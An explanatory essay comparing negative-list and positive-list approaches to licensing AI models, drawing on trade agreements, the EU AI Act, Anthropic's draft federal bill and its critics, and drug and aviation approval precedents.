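# Should AI licensing list what is forbidden or what is permitted?

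## What a negative list and a positive list are

A rule about what people may do can use either a negative list, which forbids only what appears on it, or a positive list, which permits only what appears on it. Trade lawyers, who have worked with both for three decades, also call the negative list "top-down" and the positive list "bottom-up".

The same choice comes up when a government wants to license artificial intelligence. A licence here is official permission that a company needs to develop, release or use an AI model. (It differs from a model licence, the private contract in which a developer sets terms of use for its customers.) For a model with one intended use, such as reading chest X-rays, the licence can describe that use. A general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and nobody can list in advance everything its users will try. The drafters of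 a licensing law therefore have to decide whether uses they did not foresee are permitted or forbidden.

The real difference between a negative list and a positive list is the unlisted default, which is the status of any use the list doesn't mention. A negative list of twenty forbidden uses and a positive list of two thousand permitted ones could treat every known use identically, but a new use would be permitted under the first and forbidden under the second.

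### One capability, two defaults

Suppose a company holds a licence for a general-purpose model. Some months after release, customers notice that the model can work out who wrote an anonymous text by comparing it with a few pages of a suspect's other writing. Historians and fraud investigators would like to use this ability, and so would an employer hunting for a whistleblower. Neither the company nor the drafters of the law had thought of it, so it isn't on any list.

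If the law uses a negative list, the company may advertise the new ability the same afternoon and anyone may use it. A regulator who objects must first gather evidence of harm, propose an entry and get it through whatever procedure the law prescribes. Until the entry applies, the delay harms whistleblowers, who are not party to the licence and may never learn how their employer found them.

If the law uses a positive list, the company cannot legally offer the service and the historian cannot legally use it. To change this, the company has to apply for a new entry and supply evidence that the use is safe enough, while the regulator doesn't have to act first. In the meantime, the company loses sales, and the historians and investigators go without a tool they might have used without harm, but the whistleblowers are safe, at least from employers who obey the law.

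Legislators can soften either default. With a negative list, they might let a regulator suspend an unlisted use for ninety days while it investigates. With a positive list, they might treat an application as granted if no official answers in time. The default still determines who has to act, and therefore who gains from delay.

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, includes a short negative list of banned practices. The original list did not include "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. After the apps spread, legislators added them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The new ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* (2026). The apps were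 not necessarily lawful before then, since an activity left off a negative list is still subject to other laws. Legislators noted in the regulation's preamble that the same conduct may also break those laws, including criminal law.

### What an entry can name

The entries in the example were uses. Legislators can also list capabilities, kinds of harm, particular models or particular firms, and the choice changes what counts as unlisted.

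A list of uses suits products sold for a particular purpose. Most entries in the AI Act's list of high-risk systems (*Annex III*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) begin "AI systems intended to be used", for example to catch students cheating in tests or to work out a person's credit score. The intended purpose is the one the provider gives in its instructions and sales material. The maker of a general-purpose model may have nothing that narrow in mind. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, say such AI fits badly into categories of use because it has no specific purpose.

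A capability entry avoids that problem because it applies whether or not anyone uses the capability, but someone has to test for the capability. Under a positive list of capabilities, the company in the example would have been in breach from the day of release, months before anybody noticed.

A negative list covers more uses when its entries name kinds of harm. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of the large-scale harms that concern the Commission: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. An entry such as "exposing confidential sources" would have covered the employer's search without an amendment. But the company has to guess before release whether a regulator will later decide that its customers' uses cause that harm.

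Entries that name specific models leave much less to argue about, but they go out of date with every release. Under the AI Act, the Commission must publish and update a list of the general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. Licensing law can also single out firms. In the United States, running a facility that produces or uses nuclear materials requires a licence, and the government may not issue one to any entity that it believes a foreigner owns or controls. The United States recorded that rule in its schedule to the *North American Free Trade Agreement* (NAFTA), its agreement with Canada and Mexico. A firm-based entry does not depend on what the licensed thing can do, so an unexpected capability would not change the firm's status.

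### How trade agreements use lists

In agreements on trade in services, governments make two main promises. Under market access, a government gives up certain restrictions, such as caps on the number of suppliers or on foreign shareholdings. Under national treatment, it gives foreign suppliers terms no worse than those for domestic suppliers. Lists determine which sectors these promises cover.

The usual example of a positive list is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the World Trade Organization's treaty on services, in force since 1995. Each government draws up a schedule of the sectors in which it chooses to make a commitment, a binding promise to keep the sector open to foreign suppliers. Governments can choose from about 155 subsectors in a widely used WTO classification. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, a government owes foreign suppliers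 neither market access nor national treatment where it has made no commitment.

Within a sector that it has picked, the government switches to a negative list and must write down every limitation it wants to keep. It makes an entry for each of the two promises under each of four ways of supplying a service (across the border, to customers who travel abroad, through a local branch, or by sending staff), which gives eight entries per sector. "None" means that the government keeps no limitation, and "unbound" means that it promises nothing. Adlung and Mamdouh (2013), in *How to Design Trade Agreements in Services*, a working paper from the WTO's secretariat, point out that the choice of sectors is the only positive element in the schedules governments have actually written. The European Commission likewise wrote in a factsheet, *Services and investment in EU trade deals* (2016), that a pure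 positive list does not exist, even in GATS.

NAFTA, which took effect in 1994, became the model for negative-list agreements. Under these agreements, every sector is open unless a government enters a reservation in one of two annexes.

Annex I lists existing restrictions. Each entry must identify the obligation the restriction departs from, the level of government responsible and the law in question, according to the copy of the rules published by the International Trade Administration (2023), a US agency. The government may keep the restriction but may not tighten it, a promise known as a standstill. Some agreements add a ratchet clause, which makes later loosening binding too. Annex II lists sectors where a government reserves the right to adopt "new or more restrictive" measures, in the wording of Global Affairs Canada's *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)*. Later agreements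 on this model allow the same even where no restriction exists yet.

*Overview of Various Approaches to Services Liberalization* (Stephenson, 2015), a set of training slides for African trade negotiators, summarizes the negative-list system as "List it or Lose it". A government that forgets to list a discriminatory rule has promised to abolish it. Services that nobody has invented yet are also open by default, unless the government lists an exception for them. Stephenson quotes such an exception from Japan's 2005 agreement with Mexico, in which Japan reserved the right to adopt any measure on new services in all sectors.

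The same policy can be written differently under each system. The EU wanted to keep its freedom to restrict foreign companies in water supply, and the Commission's factsheet shows three ways it did this. In GATS the EU wrote nothing, because leaving a sector off the list means making no commitment on it. In its agreement with Canada it had to enter a reservation in Annex II, keeping the right to adopt any measure on the collection, purification and distribution of water. Negotiators of the proposed Trade in Services Agreement used a positive list for market access and a negative list for national treatment, so the EU needed an entry only for national treatment.

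### Where the analogy with trade stops

Trade lists bind governments, since GATS applies to "measures by Members", whereas a licence binds firms. A government therefore keeps its freedom to regulate a sector left off its positive list, while a firm loses its freedom to pursue a use left off a positive-list licence. "List it or Lose it" does not carry over to a national AI law either, because a legislature that forgets to ban something can normally add the ban later, while a government that forgets a reservation in a trade agreement has already promised the other parties an open market.

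Leaving something off a positive list also has a different effect in a trade agreement than in a licensing law. A sector missing from a GATS schedule may be fully open, because its absence means only that the government hasn't promised to keep it open. Trade Knowledge Exchange's *GATS* describes the commitments as minimum guarantees, and Adlung and Mamdouh cite an estimate that the commitments were about 2.3 times more restrictive than the rules governments applied. A use missing from a positive-list licence, however, is unlawful. Trade figures on positive lists are therefore evidence of how cautiously governments make promises, and a positive list of the same length would be much more restrictive in a licensing law.

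"Open" also has a narrower meaning in trade. A government that has opened its hospital sector without reservation can still set standards of patient care, as long as it applies the same standards to domestic and foreign hospitals. Negative-list agreements never left firms free of regulation, so we cannot tell from their record what would happen if an AI law did.

### The layout of the EU AI Act

The AI Act combines several kinds of list with rules that do not list uses. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets out the Act's four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk.

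Article 5, which covers the unacceptable category, is a negative list. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the current text contains ten prohibitions. They include certain kinds of social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, and inferring people's emotions at work or school other than for medical or safety reasons. One prohibition contains a short positive list. Police may use live remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public spaces only to find victims of certain crimes or missing persons, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Even then, they normally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. GATS instead has negative entries inside a positive list.

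Annex III, the high-risk list, names uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. Listing a use imposes duties, such as managing risks and checking the quality of training data, rather than forbidding it. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. A provider that believes its listed system poses no significant risk may treat it as exempt, but must document that assessment before putting the system on the market. The Act also treats as high-risk some AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as safety components. The Commission can itself amend the uses in Annex III, while changing Article 5 requires new legislation. The Act imposes no specific obligations on minimal-risk systems, so unlisted uses are permitted by default.

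General-purpose models were a late addition to this design. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Gstrein and colleagues, how to regulate such models became one of the most controversial questions in the negotiations, and legislators reached a compromise only in December 2023, after a 36-hour session.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act uses criteria instead of a list of uses. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

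The company bears the burden of proof. Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the company can contest the presumption, but must then show from the model's capabilities that there is no systemic risk. A law can thus make firms bear the burden of proof without adopting a positive list.

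*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of models with systemic risk open-ended duties. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply whatever customers do with the model. They are not a licence, since the provider notifies the Commission but does not have to wait for permission.

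The model that identifies anonymous authors would have to be checked against all of these rules. No prohibition in Article 5 obviously covers it. An employer's search for a whistleblower might fall under the Annex III entry on monitoring workers' behaviour, but a historian's research would not. If the model posed systemic risk, its provider would also have to judge whether unmasking sources could do damage on a large enough scale to count as part of that risk and, if so, reduce it without waiting for a new entry.

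## The case for listing what is forbidden

Supporters of a negative list point out that a general-purpose model has a great many uses. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, made this point in 2024 while opposing a California safety bill. He wrote that an electric motor can end up in a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so the law should regulate those products and not the motor. Under a positive list for a language model, officials would have to approve rewording a letter, planning a holiday, checking a contract and thousands of other harmless uses.

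### Permission by default

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote the best-known defence of allowing whatever is not forbidden in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default", and that anyone who wants to stop an invention should first have to show that it will do serious harm. Requiring approval first stops harmless experiments along with harmful ones, and nobody can measure the loss because the products never exist. Some inventions will do damage if they don't need approval, but people can see that damage, and victims can use existing laws on fraud, negligence and defective products.

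This reasoning works only if someone can repair the damage afterwards. Thierer accepts this and allows precaution where a harm would be tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. His exception amounts to a very short negative list. The requirement that the harm be immediate is awkward for AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can use to run the model), nobody can recall them, but the harm may come a year later from someone the developer has never heard of.

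Ng's motor analogy also supports a narrower claim, that a negative list should name uses and not models. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, wrote this idea into a draft statute. The draft treats state and local rules on "model design, training, evaluation, or release" as an undue burden on interstate commerce, particularly for start-ups and open-source developers. States could still regulate uses and enforce general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and crime. Only the largest developers would have to disclose information about their models to the public.

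This division works well against an employer who uses a model to unmask a whistleblower. A court can identify the employer, prove the search and impose a fine without stopping a historian from using the same model. It works much less well against a would-be poisoner or bomber, who is already breaking the law and will ignore one more ban. In that case the developer may be the only party whose behaviour the law can still change, but a list of only forbidden uses does not cover the developer.

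### Fair warning and stated reasons

Lawyers have an older argument for negative lists: people should be able to find out in advance what is unlawful. They gained a new example on 12 June 2026, when Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He said it needed a special licence to distribute its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models anywhere in the world, or to share them with people who were not US citizens. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all its customers. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* objects that the company lost a product with millions of users over the "unexplained concerns of a few government officials". The title refers to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States and which critics of AI licensing often cite as a warning. On this view, the order was worse than the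 FDA's bureaucracy because a drug company at least knows the procedure.

Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which is also sceptical of regulation, predicted that unexplained orders would make companies delay new models. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes them as writing that the government should not "hang a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found little sign of a reasoned or transparent process behind the order and wanted Congress to pass a general framework.

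Lutnick's letter is better evidence against secrecy than against positive lists. A government could publish a positive list, give reasons for each refusal and let firms appeal, which would give firms fair warning too. But under a positive list, an official can block a new use without giving a reason, by not adding it to the list.

In the United States, this argument is made on constitutional grounds. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops people from publishing something before they have published it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced systems to get a permit first. *RTFB*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes Will Duffield of Cato calling the proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz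 replied that he would like such warnings to come from people who could tell a clearly unconstitutional bill from one that only might be. Duffield was too certain, because American courts have not settled how far releasing a model counts as speech.

### The same argument in trade

Trade economists want governments to justify their restrictions to one another. *Framework for the International Services Agreement* (Hufbauer, Jensen and Stephenson, 2012) recommended a negative list for a services agreement that a group of WTO members was then considering. Under a negative list, a ministry that wants to keep a restriction has to find it, list it for the other governments to see, and persuade its own negotiators that it is worth defending. Foreign firms also get an inventory of the barriers they face. Under a positive list, a government can keep its options open in a whole sector by leaving that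 sector off the list, without giving a reason.

The negotiators followed about half of this advice, using a negative list only for national treatment. Adlung and Mamdouh disputed the premise, arguing that governments' political will matters more than the type of list.

In an AI law, the argument would apply to bans. Legislators who write a negative list must name every ban, and a firm can ask why each one is there. A positive list bans whatever its drafters left out, and for most of that nobody wrote down a reason. But the inventory would be much less complete than in trade, because a trade annex gathers restrictions from every ministry, while an AI law would list only its own prohibitions. Firms would still have to search elsewhere for the rules on privacy, medical practice and exports that restrict the same uses. Lutnick's order rested on export controls, so a negative list in a separate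 AI law would not have warned Anthropic about it.

### Red lines

Other people want a list of prohibitions because they think some uses of AI are too dangerous to weigh case by case. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples of what to prohibit include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, using it for mass surveillance, and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human control. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at the United Nations in September 2025, and it had more than 200 prominent signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

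Thierer wants a short list so that most things stay legal, while the signatories want one so that a few things are ruled out absolutely. Governments that disagree about almost everything else in AI policy might still agree on five bans, and a short list leaves less room for bargaining over exceptions. A developer that crossed a red line could not use the model's benefits, such as curing diseases, as a defense.

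The call supports the prohibitions in a negative list, but signing it does not commit anyone to permitting whatever is unlisted. A government could adopt every red line on the organisers' list and still require a licence for all other AI. The call's bans also have no exceptions, which makes drafting harder because their boundaries have to be right the first time. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "without human control" would have to be defined far more precisely before a court could apply them.

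### The lists that companies already write

AI companies and research groups have for years listed forbidden uses in their model licences and usage policies. The best-known template is the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. BigScience, an international research collaboration, used one in 2022 for its language model BLOOM. The licence lets people use, change and share the model for any purpose not listed in an attachment. The forbidden uses include giving medical advice, impersonating someone without consent, and making fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must pass on the same restrictions.

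These licences spread quickly. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow, Cambo et al., 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023. The figure shows how easily developers can attach a list, since choosing a licence for a repository takes a few seconds. It does not measure how many users obey the list.

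Enforcing a licence is close to impossible once people can download the model. Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids military use, but Reuters found in November 2024 that researchers with links to China's army had built a military tool on an early version. Meta called the use unauthorised. It could not take back the copies, and to sue, it would have needed a court with jurisdiction over the researchers. It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the developer has only a contract claim, which may not hold against someone who got the model from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

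A developer that runs the model on its own computers can enforce a list of forbidden uses more easily, because it can watch for them and close accounts. Even then, a powerful customer may refuse the list. Quartz reports that Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government put the company on a national security blacklist. According to *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, by the legal research institute LawAI, federal judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the dispute on 26 March 2026. LawAI also asks what contracts that permit "any lawful use" really allow, and who decides. Such a clause is itself a negative list, but it forbids only what the law already forbids, so the customer may do anything that no law covers.

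Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service is Not Governance at All* (2026) takes the dispute as proof that private terms cannot replace public rules. The licences do show that developers can write workable lists of forbidden uses for general-purpose models, since thousands have done so. But a company that writes its own list decides alone what to forbid, and it can change the list when a large contract is at stake. The people whom a forbidden use would hurt have no say and usually no right to sue.

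### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has also proposed a negative list for public law. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out a framework in which the US government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The framework covers only models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the same figure that the EU uses in its presumption of systemic risk. The developer must also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Four kinds of risk count as catastrophic:

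- models that make biological weapons much easier to develop
- models that find and exploit software flaws on a large scale
- models that act outside their developers' control
- models that automate AI research, which could make the other three risks worse

Anthropic then turned the framework into legislative language and circulated it confidentially in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. It gave the government much narrower power to block a model than the framework had. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could stop a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm had to be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and it had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's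 control.

The draft's grounds for blocking omit automated AI research, the fourth risk in June. Other provisions of the draft deal with it, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, counts them among the draft's good points. The requirement that a danger be imminent makes it harder to defend the omission on the ground that automated research does its damage through the other three risks. Suppose a model helps its developer build, within six months, a successor that nobody can control. Officials could not easily show that the first model posed an imminent danger, and by the time they could show that the successor did, it would already exist.

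The thresholds, which come from Californian law, also exclude many harms. If criminals used a model to steal $500 from each of a million people, the damage would be $500 million, half the draft's $1 billion threshold. An employer's use of a model to find a whistleblower would fall far below it. The government would have to rely on other laws in such cases, and the draft does not change existing laws on child safety and civil rights.

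A block would start with an outside evaluator, whom the developer would have to hire. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department could not order the developer to stop, so it would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings.

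The judge would then decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. American judges often give some weight to an agency's technical findings because its staff know the field better than a court does. Under this draft, a judge with no training in machine learning would have to decide independently whether a model was likely to help someone kill more than 50 people. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. No other agency or official could suspend the model.

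The list may not give developers the fair warning it promises. "More than 50 people" is a precise threshold, but before a release people can only estimate how many victims there might be, and their estimates differ. A developer could read the list carefully and still not know whether a new model would be forbidden.

### The critics

Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI policy publication Transformer, considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026. His main objections were about who checks the models and who can stop them. The draft sets no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, who certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". In its June framework, Anthropic had itself asked governments and industry to set standards for evaluators.

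Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft requires the court to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm to the public from leaving it in use. He also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law, because it would override some state powers to suspend one.

Hashim also called the draft rigid, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would have to come from Congress. Only this objection concerns the negative list itself. The others concern procedure, and Congress could meet them by licensing evaluators or rewriting the instructions to the judge while keeping the same three dangers on the list.

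Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects mainly to the sequence, arguing that when a mistake could be permanent, the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court later. He concludes from the June order that officials already do this, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and that a formal power with a quick appeal would be an improvement. Thierer and Chilson had taken the same order as a warning against government intervention.

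### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days of the leak. He described the draft as a translation of the June framework that did not include everything the company wanted. He conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised a revision. He also thought it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds. He conceded less on blocking, writing that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. But he accepted that too strict a standard would leave the power unused in a real emergency.

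Cimino compared the court petition with the urgent procedures in workplace and chemical safety law. Mowshowitz replied that those laws deal with ordinary dangers, and that even in workplace safety the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. Anthropic's own comparison therefore supports a faster procedure than the one critics saw in its draft.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 30 November with five principles for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A week later he answered a critic at length on X, and 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) carries the full reply in Chinese. Amodei promised to support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and the power to hold back a model on safety grounds. He also wanted waiting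 periods to slow the cycle in which AI systems help to build their successors. The law would thus again cover the fourth risk from June, through a compulsory delay that applies whether or not anyone can prove an imminent danger.

Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes: the text looked like a complete bill, and it overrode too much state law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that he said the team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text.

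Amodei continued to defend judicial review. He argued that an agency with arbitrary power over releases never has to develop a disciplined procedure and may approve more than it should, while an agency that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. This is the best argument anyone in the dispute has made for negative lists, because it claims that the duty to give reasons protects the public as well as the developer. However, Amodei offered it as an observation and named no agencies against which a reader could check it.

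The argument also doesn't settle the dispute with Mowshowitz, who agrees that officials should have to justify themselves in court. The dispute is over whether customers can keep using the model until the judge decides. Anthropic seems to have held to its position in private as well. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* cites the news outlet Punchbowl, whose sources said that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold. One disagreement was over giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

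## The case for listing what is permitted

Supporters of listing what is permitted begin their case with harms that are irreversible and catastrophic, for which Thierer would also allow precaution. They also argue that a developer knows more about its model than any official does, so it should have to show that a use is safe before that use becomes lawful.

Supporters of listing what is permitted favour American drug law as a precedent. In 1937 the company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a popular drug for throat infections after testing its flavour, appearance and smell. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models much as the United States approves aircraft, the liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and gave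 the agency 60 days to object.

In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the FDA, had no proof that the drug was dangerous. She kept finding the evidence incomplete, which held up the application until European doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in late 1961. Thousands of affected children were born abroad, while *Certified Safe* counts 17 in the United States. Kelsey's doubts were enough to hold up the drug under a positive list, but a negative list would have required her to prove a harm that nobody had yet discovered.

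Most of the American cases came from tablets that the company gave more than 1,000 doctors as a "trial", which the law at the time hardly regulated. AI developers also let staff and testers use a model before its release, so a rule that covers only sales would leave a similar gap. Thierer could reply that people also die while a reviewer delays a good drug.

### Unlawful until proven otherwise

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) apply Kelsey's default to AI. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider would have to convince a public authority that the system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. The provider would justify this in writing, and the public could read at least a summary. Audits and renewals would follow, because a firm can break the promises it made to get a licence.

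Malgieri and Pasquale find half of this rule in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It makes organisations prove that they handle personal data lawfully, which the two scholars read as a presumption that automated decisions are illegal until someone justifies them. But organisations don't have to ask permission first, so the presumption matters only once somebody investigates.

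One of their examples is a study of people who had searched Bing for information on Parkinson's disease, which found tremors in their mouse movements too slight for a human to notice. A regulator could license doctors to use the pattern to offer early diagnosis, and refuse anyone without a health reason for making the inference, such as an insurer looking for people to turn away. It could likewise license historians to use the model that identifies anonymous authors, and refuse the employer.

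Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that late bans hurt users. Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT in early 2023, when many people already relied on them. They support both decisions, but say that by then the regulator would have harmed people whether it acted or not. Their evidence of distress among users comes from news reports. Still, it is easier to refuse a product that nobody uses yet, as the effect of the government's June 2026 order on Anthropic's customers showed.

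The article is less clear about how much AI would need a licence. Its conclusion proposes a presumption of unlawfulness for high-risk AI, defined by the EU's product safety laws and the eight areas in the AI Act. Legislators would list the sensitive areas, and all other uses would need no licence. Elsewhere, however, the article calls that list too rigid and says the duty to justify would apply to any AI system. A company that adapts a general-purpose model to screen job applicants would need a licence under either version, but the company that built the model would need one only under the broader version.

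### Licences for training as well as release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the company that built the model. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They doubt that rules for particular uses are enough, because dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power, but particular skills can improve suddenly, and nobody can test for every task. Users also find abilities after release, as when people discovered that language models solve more problems if told to reason step by step.

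By then it may be too late to recall the model. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers who applied access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

Anderljung and colleagues consider requiring a licence to widely release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models), and possibly another to develop one. A development licence would address risks that arise before release, when thieves can steal the model and the developer may already be using it internally. To get this licence, a company might have to protect the model's weights against theft and assess the risks before it starts training. The United States already has similar rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before they can fly, and for certain dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register and accept inspections.

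The paper heavily qualifies this proposal. It would license only the riskiest activities, and says that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers too much. Regulating too early could write the wrong tests into law or slow down safety research, and officials who know less than the industry may end up serving its interests. A licence can also protect established companies from new competitors.

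Dario Amodei has said that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. If so, tests before release will miss those things, and a licence will cover only the dangers that somebody thought to look for. This is a good argument for requiring a new approval when a new ability turns up, though it also gives regulators reason to doubt the original approval.

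Under the procedure described in *Certified Safe*, a developer would need authorisation before training a model above some large threshold of computation. To apply, it would submit a timetable, a forecast of the model's capabilities and its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to show that the model met each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating the conditions under which the developer could legally deploy the model.

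The procedure comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each type of aircraft. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010. A collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, but the long-run record is still very good. AI regulators could not simply copy the procedure. Aircraft engineers know what makes a wing fail, but by the proposal's own account, nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would make an AI model safe to release, or reliable experiments for testing them.

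In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on the results of required experiments. They doubt that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define. A drug is the same molecule in every pill, but customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. Several companies may also handle a model between training and use, and its risks may spread. A drug trial estimates the chance of side effects, whereas nobody can yet put meaningful odds on some harms from AI. They leave open the possibility of approval regulation later, and want governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve the tests.

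### Making the developer disclose what it knows

The economic argument for a positive list comes from contract law. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner asked how courts should fill gaps in contracts. The usual answer was to supply whatever term most people would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes use a "penalty default", a term that the better-informed party would dislike, so that this party has to ask for a different one.

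Their main example was the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. After that, a mill owner with a lot to lose had a reason to say so in advance, and the carrier could then take more care or charge more.

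Suppose a developer suspects its model can identify anonymous authors. Under a negative list, the developer gains nothing by telling the regulator, who might respond with a ban. Under a positive list, it must tell the regulator before it can sell this ability as a service. It will apply if the profit from an approved service, multiplied by the chance of approval, is greater than the cost of testing and applying. If testing and applying cost $2 million and the service would earn a profit of $20 million, the developer will apply whenever it sees more than a 10% chance of approval.

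By the same calculation, a positive list keeps a harmless use illegal when nobody can make money by proving it harmless. If only historians want the tool and it would earn $500,000, the company will never spend $2 million on tests, even if it is certain to pass. Legislators could lower *C* for small or non-commercial uses, but they would get less evidence.

A penalty default also rewards disclosure whether or not it is honest. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Because Boeing needed the FAA's approval, its employees had a reason to hide the problem. A regulator that relies on developers' evidence must therefore be able to repeat their tests and punish lies. Developers also can't disclose abilities they don't know about. A positive list gives them a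 reason to look for abilities they can sell and dangers they must address on the application form, but much less reason to look for other dangers.

### What a positive list could contain

For a general-purpose model, a positive list could name approved uses, approved settings or a tested range of capabilities.

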